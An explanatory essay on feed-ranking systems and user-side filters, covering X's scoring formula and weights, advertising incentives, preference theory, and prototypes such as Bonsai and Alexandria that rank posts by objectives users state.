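# Curation systems that serve users rather than advertisers: design options and how they fail

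## How a feed is assembled, and what the advertiser changes

A curation system is any process, human or automatic, that selects and orders items for a person to see. Editors do this when they lay out a front page, and librarians do it when they fill a display table. The largest curation systems are now the automatic feeds of social networks, video services and news apps, which pick a few dozen items for each visitor from a stock that can number in the billions. Advertising pays for most of these feeds, and most of them order items by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits each item is likely to produce.

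A user-side filter is a curation system whose objective comes from the reader or someone acting on the reader's behalf. The software can run inside the platform, in the reader's browser or on another company's servers.

A nurse who checks a social network after each shift might want local news, new research in their field, friends' posts and less political anger. They still click on angry posts most evenings and occasionally reply to one. An engagement feed chooses posts based on that activity, with no record of what the nurse would say they want if asked.

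### Retrieval, ranking and assembly

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by a working group of recommender-system researchers and former industry staff, divides the work of a feed into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Retrieval, which the guide calls candidate generation, then uses very little computation to select a pool of plausible items from the rest, because examining billions of items closely for each visit is impractical. Ranking scores every item in the pool. A last stage changes the order for secondary reasons, such as avoiding five posts in a row from one author.

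X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest place to watch this happen. At the start of 2026 it was the only major social network to have published parts of its feed code, as Engadget reported in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced what the 2025 release does when someone opens the "For You" timeline:

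1. The system gathers some 1,700 posts. Part of the pool comes from accounts the user follows. The rest comes from strangers, by way of about 35 separate sources that match posts to the user's inferred interests.
2. Filters drop posts that are more than 48 hours old and posts the user has already seen.
3. A model predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of 15 kinds of engagement. A weighted sum of the 15 is the post's base score.
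4. Multipliers adjust that score. By the code's defaults a post from a stranger keeps 0.75 of it, and so does a reply, which leaves a stranger's reply with 0.5625. Another multiplier spreads out the authors.
5. The system assembles the timeline from the ranked posts and about twenty other modules, among them advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of one version of the code, reports that 50 posts survive the scoring and the user sees 35. The other 15 are spares to fill gaps left by a further round of safety checks after ranking.

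### The scoring formula

Most of the argument about feeds comes down to step three. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write the standard form as

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(u, i)

Here u is the user and i is the item. Each fₖ is one signal, usually the predicted probability that the user will take a particular action on the item, and wₖ is its weight, which can be negative. Some signals don't depend on the user, such as an estimate of how likely the item is to violate the rules. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, who closely follows X's code releases, interprets the December 2026 weights as 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". At those weights, it would take nearly 79 likes, each predicted with certainty, to cancel one equally certain "not interested".

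Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the prediction and the weight in each term are different kinds of thing. The prediction can be accurate or inaccurate. The weight is the platform's judgment of how much a reaction is worth, which better predictions can't settle.

Suppose a local paper's story about a clinic closing and a furious post about a senator compete for the top of the nurse's screen. The table uses three of the weights that X published in 2023, as Li and Gao report them. The probabilities are made up.

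| Predicted action | Weight | Clinic story | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| **Score** | | **0.57** | **0.64** |
| **Score if a reply weighs 5.0** | | **0.40** | **0.30** |

The angry post ranks first because replies contribute 0.54 of its 0.64 score, although the nurse is four times as likely to like the clinic story. The clinic story moves to the top if the reply weight is cut to 5.0, the figure X published in August 2026, and everything else stays the same, including the nurse's habits and the forecasts. The order flips at a reply weight of exactly 10.

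One pair of posts is an easy case, though. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system as a simulation, calibrated on posts from the 2024 US election. With the August 2026 weights, the new ordering had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old one. They were concerned with exposure to posts linking to unreliable sites, which increased under about three quarters of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried. They attribute this to the score being a sum, in which enough likes can always make up for missing replies. Under the 2023 weights, 27 likes count as much as one reply. They would rather scale down the score of any post that isn't predicted to draw a minimum of replies and quotes, which they treat as the thoughtful reactions.

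That remedy depends on replies being thoughtful, and X's experience gives some reason for doubt. According to Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, the reply predictor was the biggest reason people saw ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response. Users replied angrily, and their replies brought them more ragebait. The nurse's evening habit is a small example of this. A reply alone does not show whether people are having a conversation or a quarrel. X responded to the problem by multiplying the reply prediction by 15 for posts from friends.

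### How the weights get chosen

Platforms typically choose their weights by A/B test, as Carroll and colleagues note. An engineer proposes a change, such as raising the reply weight from 13.5 to 15. The platform assigns one random group of users to the new weight and keeps a second group on the old one. After some days or weeks, the team compares the two groups on a few measures, and if the new weight does better, everyone gets it. The team repeats this process for each new proposal.

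After a few hundred such tests, the weights will settle wherever the measures are highest. No one has to decide to show the nurse more anger. If people like the nurse stay four minutes longer on evenings when an argument sits near the top, and the team measures minutes, the weight that puts it there wins the test. The team won't record the nurse's irritation the next morning unless someone thinks to ask about it. A feed therefore has two objectives, the one in its scoring formula and the team's criterion for a successful test, which determines the formula's objective in the long run.

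The length of the test matters too. According to Moehring and colleagues, showing people more of what they recently clicked can raise engagement at first but tire them within months, which is one reason platforms adjust for variety. They want platforms to exempt a group of users from design changes for at least twelve months, so that tests can detect slow losses. They also observe that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, so those teams have little reason to wait a year.

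Ranking weights change often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* made that point about the 2023 release, whose published weights changed once soon after they appeared. Mick lists five successive values for "not interested" on X between August and December 2026, starting from −43.2. The first two changes are increases of exactly ten per cent each, which suggests that someone was adjusting the weight and watching the results, though that is a guess. Outsiders can follow such changes only where a platform publishes them. When Bekavac and Mayer audited the 2025 release, all 30 ranking weights were set to a default of zero, so the code showed which reactions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. X released the missing parameters in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and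 Filtering Algorithms*. Even then, nobody outside the company can confirm that X runs the published code.

### What the advertiser buys

The advertisements are added last, in fixed slots between the ranked posts, where they are roughly the same kind of nuisance as advertisements in a magazine. They have a larger effect earlier, through the measures that decide the tests.

A paper on feed design from the Knight First Amendment Institute states that social media companies sell their users' attention. They usually target session length, engagement and return visits per day because these measure how much attention they have to sell. YouTube and TikTok mostly charge advertisers for each view of an advertisement, so another ten minutes of the nurse's evening is worth money whatever the nurse's mood. Facebook and X more often charge for an action, such as a click or a purchase, which makes an active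 user more valuable than one who merely lingers. Moehring and colleagues add that engagement also produces data that improves ad targeting, which makes further engagement worth more.

When Google was still a research prototype at Stanford, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page predicted in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". For the search "cellular phone", their prototype ranked a study of how phone calls distract drivers near the top because many well-regarded pages linked to it. A search company selling phone advertisements would have had trouble defending that result to its advertisers. Brin and Page had also noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's home page when people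 searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement on that query, and a better engine might have lost that revenue by making the advertisement unnecessary.

Brin and Page worried most about bias too slight to notice, such as a small bonus for friendly companies, which they expected the market to tolerate. They argued for a competitive search engine that would be transparent and stay in the academic world. Their company, Google, later became one of the world's largest sellers of advertising.

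Advertising bias is harder to see in a feed than in a search engine because the advertiser has no need to favour or bury any particular post. The advertiser pays for attention and the platform tests how much attention each post gets, so an angry post about a senator rises even if neither wants to help or hurt the senator.

Advertising also discourages the very worst content, because advertisers dislike appearing next to material that embarrasses them and a platform has to keep a reputation they can accept. But feeds run on engagement because of measurement as well as money. Platforms often say that they want to show people what they find interesting, but they cannot observe interest directly, and according to the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, no known platform asks users about it after every item. Platforms use engagement as a proxy because it is plentiful and free. A filter with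 no advertisers behind it still has to learn from something, and the nurse's clicks will be the first data available.

### Where a user-side filter can act

Such a filter can intervene at three points in the pipeline, and they differ a good deal in reach.

The earliest place to intervene is the candidate pool, the set of posts the platform gathers before ranking them. If none of tonight's 1,700 posts comes from a nursing journal, reordering them can't put one on the nurse's screen. Carroll and colleagues raise this objection to systems that only rearrange a feed the platform has already gathered, and they designed theirs to influence retrieval as well. Changing the pool requires the platform's cooperation or separate access to the whole stock of posts.

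The next stage is weighting, where a filter can change the existing weights, as in the table, or add a term for what the user has asked for. Carroll and colleagues add the term w_control · v, where v estimates how well an item fits the user's request. Suppose v is 0.9 for the clinic story and 0.1 for the angry post, and the other weights are those from 2023. With w_control at 0.2, the clinic story ranks higher, by 0.75 to 0.66. With w_control at 0.05, the angry post still ranks higher, by 0.645 to 0.615. So a platform can add a box for users' requests and use every request in its scoring, yet change almost nothing in the feed if w_control is too low, and the platform's own tests may set that weight.

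The last point is the display, where software in the nurse's browser can hide or reorder posts after they arrive, without changing the platform's own ranking. The software can work only with those 35 posts. If it hides the fifteen angriest, the nurse has a calmer feed of twenty, but still no research in it. Third-party software that sits between platform and reader in this way is called middleware.

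Any of these filters needs an objective, and designers have three main ways of getting one. The nurse can state it in settings or in a plain sentence, which software then applies. A human curator the nurse trusts can choose the items. A statistical model can learn from the past behaviour and ratings of the nurse and other people, and predict how much the nurse will value each new item.

All of them are liable to drift. A filter can drift towards engagement when the people running it start judging it by clicks and visits and adjust it to match. It can also drift towards narrowness when it keeps supplying what the reader accepted before, until little else gets through. This is called a filter bubble if the reader can hardly notice it. Drift towards engagement would bring the senator back into the nurse's feed within a few months. Drift towards narrowness might leave the nurse well supplied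 with papers on wound care but unaware that the clinic had closed.

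## What it means for a filter to serve its user

The nurse's feed keeps showing the senator because the nurse keeps clicking on those posts. To judge whether this is a failure, we need some idea of what the nurse wants, and there is more than one way to get it. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from what they do. A stated preference is what the person says they want, in a setting, a request, a rating or a survey. A reflective preference is what they would endorse wanting after thinking it over. The nurse's revealed preference is for angry political posts, while their stated preference is for nursing research. Their reflective preference is unknown because nobody has yet asked them to think it over.

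In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) recalls the economist Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that a person's actions don't settle what they prefer. Someone who lights a cigarette may be enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack, and an onlooker can't tell which. Brown applies this to a user who skips one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. The platform records the same twelve seconds whatever the reason. The user may like such videos. The video may have merely caught their eye, and they may have no view on it, wish they had watched the one they skipped, or think both a waste of time. They may have been watching with loathing, or their spouse may have started talking.

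The obvious alternative is to ask people what they want. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to build a feed for an invented person, they chose better sources, and they found the result more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. The study can't show how common this gap between stated preferences and behaviour is, because the researchers excluded four people who didn't have it. Choosing for an invented person is also easier than choosing for oneself when tired after work.

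Kim and colleagues treat a stated preference as a proxy for what someone would choose after careful thought. This proxy fails in some of the cases where a filter's user most needs help.

### Three hard cases

A recovering gambler who clicks on every betting post has a revealed preference for more of them. If he has told the filter to block gambling, his stated preference matches his considered one, and the filter should ignore the clicks. But if he ticks a box late one night to receive betting offers, he has stated a preference for the thing he is trying to give up.

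English courts faced a version of this problem in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026). Between 2017 and 2019, the betting company Sky Betting and Gaming tracked a problem gambler with cookies, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing. He lost money and sued. The trial judge accepted that he had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but found that his autonomy was impaired and that he had not consented freely enough. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned that decision and sent the case back to the High Court. It held that the test of consent is objective. A company must show a clear act of agreement that was free, specific, informed and unambiguous, but it need not prove what was in the customer's mind, and the customer's vulnerability is not relevant.

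The court was interpreting data-protection law, and one of its reasons was the need for legal and practical certainty. A website's operator can't examine each visitor's state of mind. So the gambler could validly consent to everything a filter does, and the filter could still harm him.

A different difficulty arises when a user asks for posts that make the other party look stupid and enjoys reading all of them. The user's clicks then match the request. Reflection might change the user's mind, but plenty of people would think it over and ask for more. Brown's account of authenticity draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. On that account, a person can wholeheartedly endorse contempt. Brown mentions that another philosopher, Charles Taylor, would also require second-order desires to relate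 to publicly shared values before living by them counts as a moral ideal.

Under Taylor's condition, though, "serving the user" starts to mean "serving the user if they are decent". Kim and colleagues cite Gabriel's distinction between what someone would desire if rational and informed, what is best for them, and what is morally right. A filter might satisfy this user's informed desires and still be morally wrong. It seems more honest to admit that such a filter serves its user, and that the people in the posts have a separate complaint, than to redefine the user's wants so that the complaint no longer applies.

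People also don't always act on their ambitions. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) relate that one of them joined Netflix when it still posted DVDs, ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually watched it on a fifteen-hour flight. An engagement model would have counted the unwatched return as a lack of interest in the film, while a filter based on orders would have kept sending epics.

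Anwar and colleagues explain this by giving each item two values for each person. Enrichment is what the person gets from consuming it, and temptation is its pull in the moment. People choose whichever available option has the highest value of

λ · enrichment + (1 − λ) · temptation

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that enrichment carries in the choice. The options include whatever the person could do away from the platform. Suppose the nurse's λ is 0.4 and the options are these, with invented values:

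| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research review | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Nursing podcast | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Game on the nurse's phone | 2 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Video of a political row | 1 | 10 | 6.4 |

If a filter offers only the review, the nurse plays the game instead and gets an enrichment of 2. If it offers the podcast, the nurse listens and gets 6. If it offers both the podcast and the political video, the nurse watches the video and gets 1. On a long flight with no game, the review would be the best thing to offer. Anwar and colleagues therefore want a recommender to maximise the enrichment of what people consume, which can differ a good deal from the enrichment of what it recommends. It may be best to recommend nothing to a student who should be revising for an exam.

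To tell the two values apart, they assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. Their method did better than competing methods in simulations and on a set of film ratings. They expect it to work better on YouTube or Netflix, where people pick what to watch, than on X, where seeing a post is almost the same as reading it.

Revealed preference is still useful, even to someone who rejects it as a definition of serving, because it helps predict which worthwhile things a person will actually take up. It can also bring out wants that nobody has stated. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending lesbian storylines and a "sapphic" playlist. She could hardly have asked for them beforehand. Brown cautions that users seldom know why a feed shows them something. A man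 who thinks such recommendations reflect his own behaviour may be getting them because of his neighbourhood.

### The case for removing the advertisers

Many people who dislike engagement feeds blame the business model. Their argument, set out in full, goes like this:

1. A platform that advertisers pay earns more when people engage more, so it tunes its feed for engagement.
2. Engagement differs from the user's good, so a feed tuned for engagement lets the user down.
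3. An operator without advertisers has no reason to prefer engagement to the user's good, and will aim at the user's good.
4. An operator that aims at the user's good, and has enough data and skill, will achieve it.
5. So removing the advertisers produces a filter that serves its user.

The way platforms choose their weights supports the premise about advertising, and there is also good evidence that engagement can differ from what is good for the user. Brown reports an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. With no reward for doing so, 78 per cent of participants set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. People who were happy with their phone use would have had little reason to set such limits.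 In an audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues, users were also more satisfied with political tweets picked by stated preference than with those the platform had picked by engagement.

The premise about motives is weaker, since a service funded by subscriptions also has a reason to keep people coming back. People rarely question the premise that good intentions are enough, but *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) does. It argues that even a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy will fail if it infers what they want from their behavior.

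They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and, meaning well, refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away, though a refill would probably have been welcome if the bowl had held salad. The host can't tell these situations apart by looking at empty bowls. A platform is in a worse position because it can search an enormous stock of content for whatever people find hardest to stop consuming.

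### A model of the divided user

Kleinberg and colleagues divide the user into an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2. The user sees posts or videos one at a time, and system 1 reacts to each one first. With probability p, which they call the content's moreishness, the item appeals to system 1 and the user moves straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave.

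In this model, the user's welfare is the net value system 2 gets. While system 2 is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average, but the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q, called the span. Once it has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to it, and the user still gives up W for each one.

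A session therefore has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going. That lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. Adding the two phases gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), or zero if this is negative

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), while the user takes part

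Utility can't fall below zero because system 2 also decides whether to open the app. It knows how system 1 will behave once the app is open, and if it expects a loss, the user stays away.

Suppose that for the nurse v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and that the platform tries more and more moreish content:

| Moreishness p | Items wanted | Items not wanted | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
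| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The platform observes only session length, which rises from 5 to 6, then to 9 and 10. If the platform assumes that longer sessions mean happier users, every change looks like an improvement. Meanwhile, the nurse's utility falls from 5 to zero. After one more such change, the nurse deletes the app, even though sessions had never been longer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

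Sessions of ten items aren't bad in themselves. If p stays at 0 and the span q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the nurse's sessions average ten items, as in the fourth row of the table. The nurse wants all ten and has a utility of 10.

None of this involves advertising, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that the problem applies to altruistic third parties too. In their example, a browser plug-in re-ranks a feed according to the user's activity. If it has no other information, it will have to favour whatever engages the user more, just as the platform would. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a filter serve users by changing who runs it while still relying on the platform's data. Software in the nurse's browser can move the senator down the page, but it needs some basis other than clicks for doing so.

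### When engagement is a good guide

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement can be a good guide to users' welfare. If a platform improves its content so that v and q both rise while p stays at zero, sessions get longer and users get happier. More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and every item is worth about the same.

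In real content, the more moreish items may well also be more enjoyable. Suppose the nurse's v is 2 + 0.8p, and W and q are as before. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, session length and utility both rise from 5 to 6. After that, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls. By the time p reaches about 0.9, sessions last nearly fourteen items and utility is back to zero. A platform that follows engagement therefore helps the nurse at first and then takes away all of the benefit, and it can't tell from session lengths where it should have stopped.

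Engagement can be a misleading measure of utility even when impulse plays no part. For example, people would watch an average of two items of a short repair guide with v = 3 and q = 0.5, and get a utility of 4. A padded series with v = 1.2 and q = 0.9 would hold them for ten items, because they would take longer to learn what they came for, but their utility would be only 2.

An operator can learn more by looking at more than session length. In the model, system 2 controls whether a user opens the app, so longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are a warning sign. Break reminders also provide evidence, because a user who leaves as soon as one appears was probably staying on impulse. Even a few surveys can show whether people are more or less satisfied after long sessions. A plug-in can't count a platform's visitors, but it could display a reminder or a survey question.

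Users might also try to correct a feed by refusing to click. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) examines the burden this would place on them. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working, but the service gains more from playing an artist who keeps the listener on for longer. Refusing the tempting tracks signals what kind of listener this is and discourages the service from playing more of them. But each refusal is a burden on the listener, so the work of correcting the system falls on the person it is distracting.

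Some theoretical results look more encouraging. In the model of *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a recommender that takes account of utility gets close to the best possible result for users while giving up very little engagement. If real platforms were like that, many of them could serve their users better right away without losing much engagement. However, the model leaves out people with inconsistent preferences, a case the paper defers to later work, so the result may not hold for the nurse.

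### Why should the reflective self win?

Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they treat system 2's preferences as the user's "actual" preferences. This choice can be criticized as paternalistic. The guest enjoyed the chips, and it isn't obvious why their disapproval of eating them should count for more than their enjoyment.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without them. They argue that these economists imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person's psychology. Their example is Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake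 would bring and how much good the fruit would do. But there may be no correct rate of exchange between pleasure and health, in which case reasoning alone won't settle the choice. He could go on taking whichever was more prominent without breaking any rule of logic, so Joe may have no hidden true preference for the cafeteria to find.

They also doubt that system 2 is equipped for the role. In the psychological theory the terms come from, deliberate thought evolved later than automatic thought and often only helps when automatic thought runs into difficulty, so there is no particular reason to expect it to have a full set of preferences of its own. Thoma (2020), discussing a later book in which Sugden develops the argument, calls the critique powerful.

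It applies to much of what feeds contain. If the nurse watches a cookery video one evening and football the next, depending on which the feed shows first, a designer who claims to know which the nurse "really" prefers is probably making it up.

The gambler is different, and Frankfurt's work helps to explain why. In a 1971 passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, he describes an unwilling addict who can meaningfully say that what moves him to take the drug is "a force other than his own". The addict has sided with one of two conflicting desires. Frankfurt contrasts him with the "wanton", who doesn't care which of his conflicting desires wins. On this view, reflection has authority because the person has identified with one of his desires, whether or not he is especially rational, so there is no need to posit an inner agent. Infante and colleagues themselves allow that a two-part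 model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails.

This reply has a limit, because people don't always have a settled second-order desire. Brown accepts that we partly create such desires over a lifetime, and that some preferences form only when somebody asks about them. A filter that asks its user about these desires may therefore influence the answer.

A second reply, from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, avoids the question of which self is real. As Infante and colleagues present his view, people's preferences are usually good evidence of their well-being, but satisfying those preferences isn't what well-being consists in. The evidence becomes poor when inattention, short-sightedness or addiction distorts the preferences. A filter designer could then prefer the gambler's considered request to his clicks because the request is better evidence of what is good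 for him. In *On the Econ within* (2016), their response to Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. But under his view someone still has to decide what counts as a distortion, and a designer who dislikes football could be tempted to treat a user's interest in it as one.

Another argument is that nobody can avoid taking a side. Infante and colleagues trace it to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's example of a cafeteria, whose director has to put something at the front of the counter. If the customers' choices depend on the display, she can't escape responsibility by giving them what they would have chosen anyway. A feed also has to put something first, and ranking by clicks favours system 1 whenever it disagrees with system 2. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an engagement feed is neutral, but it doesn't help the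 director find out what Joe prefers.

The designer can ask the user and be open about what she does with the answer. Hausman and Welch object to methods that exploit people's psychological weaknesses, even when the aim is to benefit them, because such methods reduce people's control over their own choices. They have no such objection to rational persuasion. By that standard, a filter may ask the nurse whether to show less politics, but it shouldn't quietly remove the senator because its designer thinks the nurse would be better off.

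Infante and colleagues suggest thinking of citizens as principals and public officials as their agents, who might be expected to respect even inconsistent choices. A filter could be an agent in this sense. It would follow the nurse's clicks on cookery and football, where the nurse has given no instruction, and block betting posts for the gambler because he told it to. If he tells it at two in the morning to unblock them, the filter has two conflicting instructions from him, and it can follow the right one only if he has already said which should count. People in the phone experiment did this when they chose limits they couldn't easily override.

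## Filters built from objectives the user states

To act on the nurse's wish for research, local news and less political anger, a feed needs a way to turn that wish into a score for each post. The simplest methods, such as word lists, leave most of this work to the nurse. More sophisticated methods give the work to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but this can introduce kinds of error that word lists don't have.

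### Keywords

The nurse could put the senator's surname on a mute list, which would remove every post containing it. This takes little computation, and the nurse can always tell why a post is missing. But it would also remove the local paper's report that the senator has promised to save the clinic, and it would miss a furious post that calls the senator "that clown" without using the surname.

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user of the social network Bluesky who had muted 30 keywords and still saw political posts. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) reports that keyword rules caught both too much and too little when ten people tried out feed-building software. One participant excluded a dietary term and ended up with an almost empty feed. Another wanted new papers in one area of physics and realised that the rule might look for the words "quantum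 physics", which hardly any such paper would contain.

The first participant's feed came back when they switched the rule from matching the word to matching the topic. To match topics, Pilot uses a language model to attach short topic tags to every post. A rule looks for the same tag and, if it finds none, for tags with a similar meaning. Goyal and colleagues set a stricter test for hiding a post than for promoting one, because people notice a wrongly promoted post but can't notice a wrongly hidden one.

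### Sliders and menus of values

A mute list keeps a post or removes it, while a slider lets the user ask for somewhat more or less of something. MySky, which Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta described in September 2026, has sliders for the sources of posts, how the feed ranks them and how varied the result is. The variety slider is unusual because whether a post adds variety depends on the posts around it, so a rule that judges each post separately can't control it. Six of the ten people who tried Pilot wanted more variety or balance, or a steady supply of unfamiliar things, but none of Pilot's controls could provide that directly.

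MySky has over 60,000 daily users, whereas the largest experiment with the academic systems involved 400 people. This shows that feeds with such controls can attract many users. But a count of daily users measures engagement, and doesn't show how many of them have moved a slider or whether the feed then gave them what they wanted.

The labels on the sliders limit what people can ask for. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to provide enough labels for nearly everyone. They started with 145 values from six published lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a taxonomy of what Reddit communities care about. They dropped any value that a single post can't express and merged those that tended to appear in the same posts. This left a library of 78 values, ranging from "Wisdom" to "Spam, Reposts, Bots".

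Their browser extension collects about 70 posts from the user's feed on X. A language model then rates how strongly each post expresses each value the user has chosen, with 0 for absent, 1 for weak and 2 for strong. The user sets a weight for each value, from 0.1 to 1, and can make it negative to see less of something. The score of post i is

score(i) = Σᵥ wᵥ · rᵢᵥ

where rᵢᵥ is the rating of the post on value v and wᵥ is the user's weight. This is the same kind of weighted sum that an engagement feed uses, with values in place of predicted clicks. Here is what it might do for the nurse, with invented ratings:

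| Post | Knowledge (+1.0) | Compassion (+0.5) | Offensive content (−0.8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic story | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Furious post about hospital cuts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Wound-care study | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Furious post about the senator | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.6 |

The senator's post ranks last. The post about hospital cuts still ranks above the study because its compassion offsets its offensiveness, just as likes can offset missing replies in X's formula. The nurse may be glad to see the hospital post, but can't use the sliders to say so or to object.

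In interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library of 78 values to a single published list. Kolluri and colleagues then had 257 people use the extension for ten minutes, some with the full library and the rest with one of the six lists. Those with the full library adjusted about half of the values on average, and 31.8 per cent of them adjusted even the least popular one. They also seemed to choose more precisely. People with a single list gave "Equality" an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.07 among people with the full library, who may have found something closer to what they meant in "Tolerance" or "Broadminded".

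This is decent evidence that people differ in what they would ask for, and that a short menu doesn't cover those differences. It is much weaker evidence that the resulting feeds serve them, because the experiment compared two menus and recorded the settings people chose, not whether they liked their new feed better than X's. People also had only about ten minutes with the new sliders, so they may have changed some of them out of curiosity.

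### Written instructions

With Bonsai, the system that El Malki and colleagues built for Bluesky, the nurse can simply write a description of the feed. Bluesky lets outsiders define feeds to which any user can subscribe, so software of this kind can choose its own pool of posts there, which a browser extension on X can't do. Bonsai works in four modules:

1. **Planning.** A language model turns the description into suggested sources and a list of things to include or limit, all of which the nurse can edit. It draws on a stored collection of 1,277 feeds, 300 lists and 205 "starter packs", which are ready-made sets of accounts, and it also suggests searches.
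2. **Sourcing.** The software fetches up to 100 posts from each source, going back 96 hours, and then checks for new ones every half-hour.
3. **Curating.** The model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the nurse's list. A post that fits a strong preference gets 8 to 10, one that the list doesn't cover gets 3 or 4, and one on a forbidden subject gets 0 and disappears.
4. **Ranking.** The software orders the posts by relevance, by recency and by popularity, and combines the three orderings. The nurse picks one of four presets that decide how much each ordering counts.

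Popularity here means likes plus three times reposts plus twice replies, so other people's engagement can still affect the ranking. If the nurse chooses the "Trending" preset, an angry post that got past the third module can move up the ranking again.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. One was pleased to get colleagues' research posts without their political ones, which muting an account can't do. Another felt free to like and reply again, because those actions no longer affected what the feed showed next. Four participants kept refining their feeds and thought the effort worthwhile, and five were content with roughly the first version. The other six found their first feed disappointing and either gave up on it or built a different one. El Malki told Princeton Engineering that not all users are ready to put in the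 effort.

El Malki and colleagues also asked seven annotators to compare posts from 14 of the feeds with the owners' written instructions. The annotators judged 70 per cent of the posts relevant and 16 per cent irrelevant, and said the system should have excluded another 7 per cent. That is a respectable result for a prototype, but the annotators could not check whether the instructions described what the owners wanted.

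Bonsai could not meet some requests. One participant asked for people living nearby and for accounts that their own contacts followed. Bonsai had no data on either but built a feed anyway, and the participant found it overwhelming because it was full of strangers. The nurse's request for local news could fail in the same way if the town's paper isn't among the sources. A system that told the user it couldn't find local posts would be more useful than one that showed other posts without explanation.

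### Interviews that draw out a wish

People also leave things out when they describe the feed they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues argue in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) that most people can't foresee the choices a feed will have to make for them. One participant asked for live sports scores and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. Another asked for news of "my community" without naming it.

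Their remedy is to have a language model interview the user. The questions cover the purpose of the feed first, then its topics, then the qualities of a good post, such as its tone or whether it links to a source. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The nurse might have to decide whether the feed is for learning things to use at work or for winding down after a shift, and whether hospital management counts as nursing. The model then turns the answers into a detailed specification, with examples of posts that deserve high and low scores.

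A language model then applies the specification in two passes. The first removes posts that are plainly irrelevant or unwanted, and the second rates the rest. Popowski and colleagues found that when a single pass did both jobs, posts on a subject the user had ruled out could still score highly if they matched the user's other wishes.

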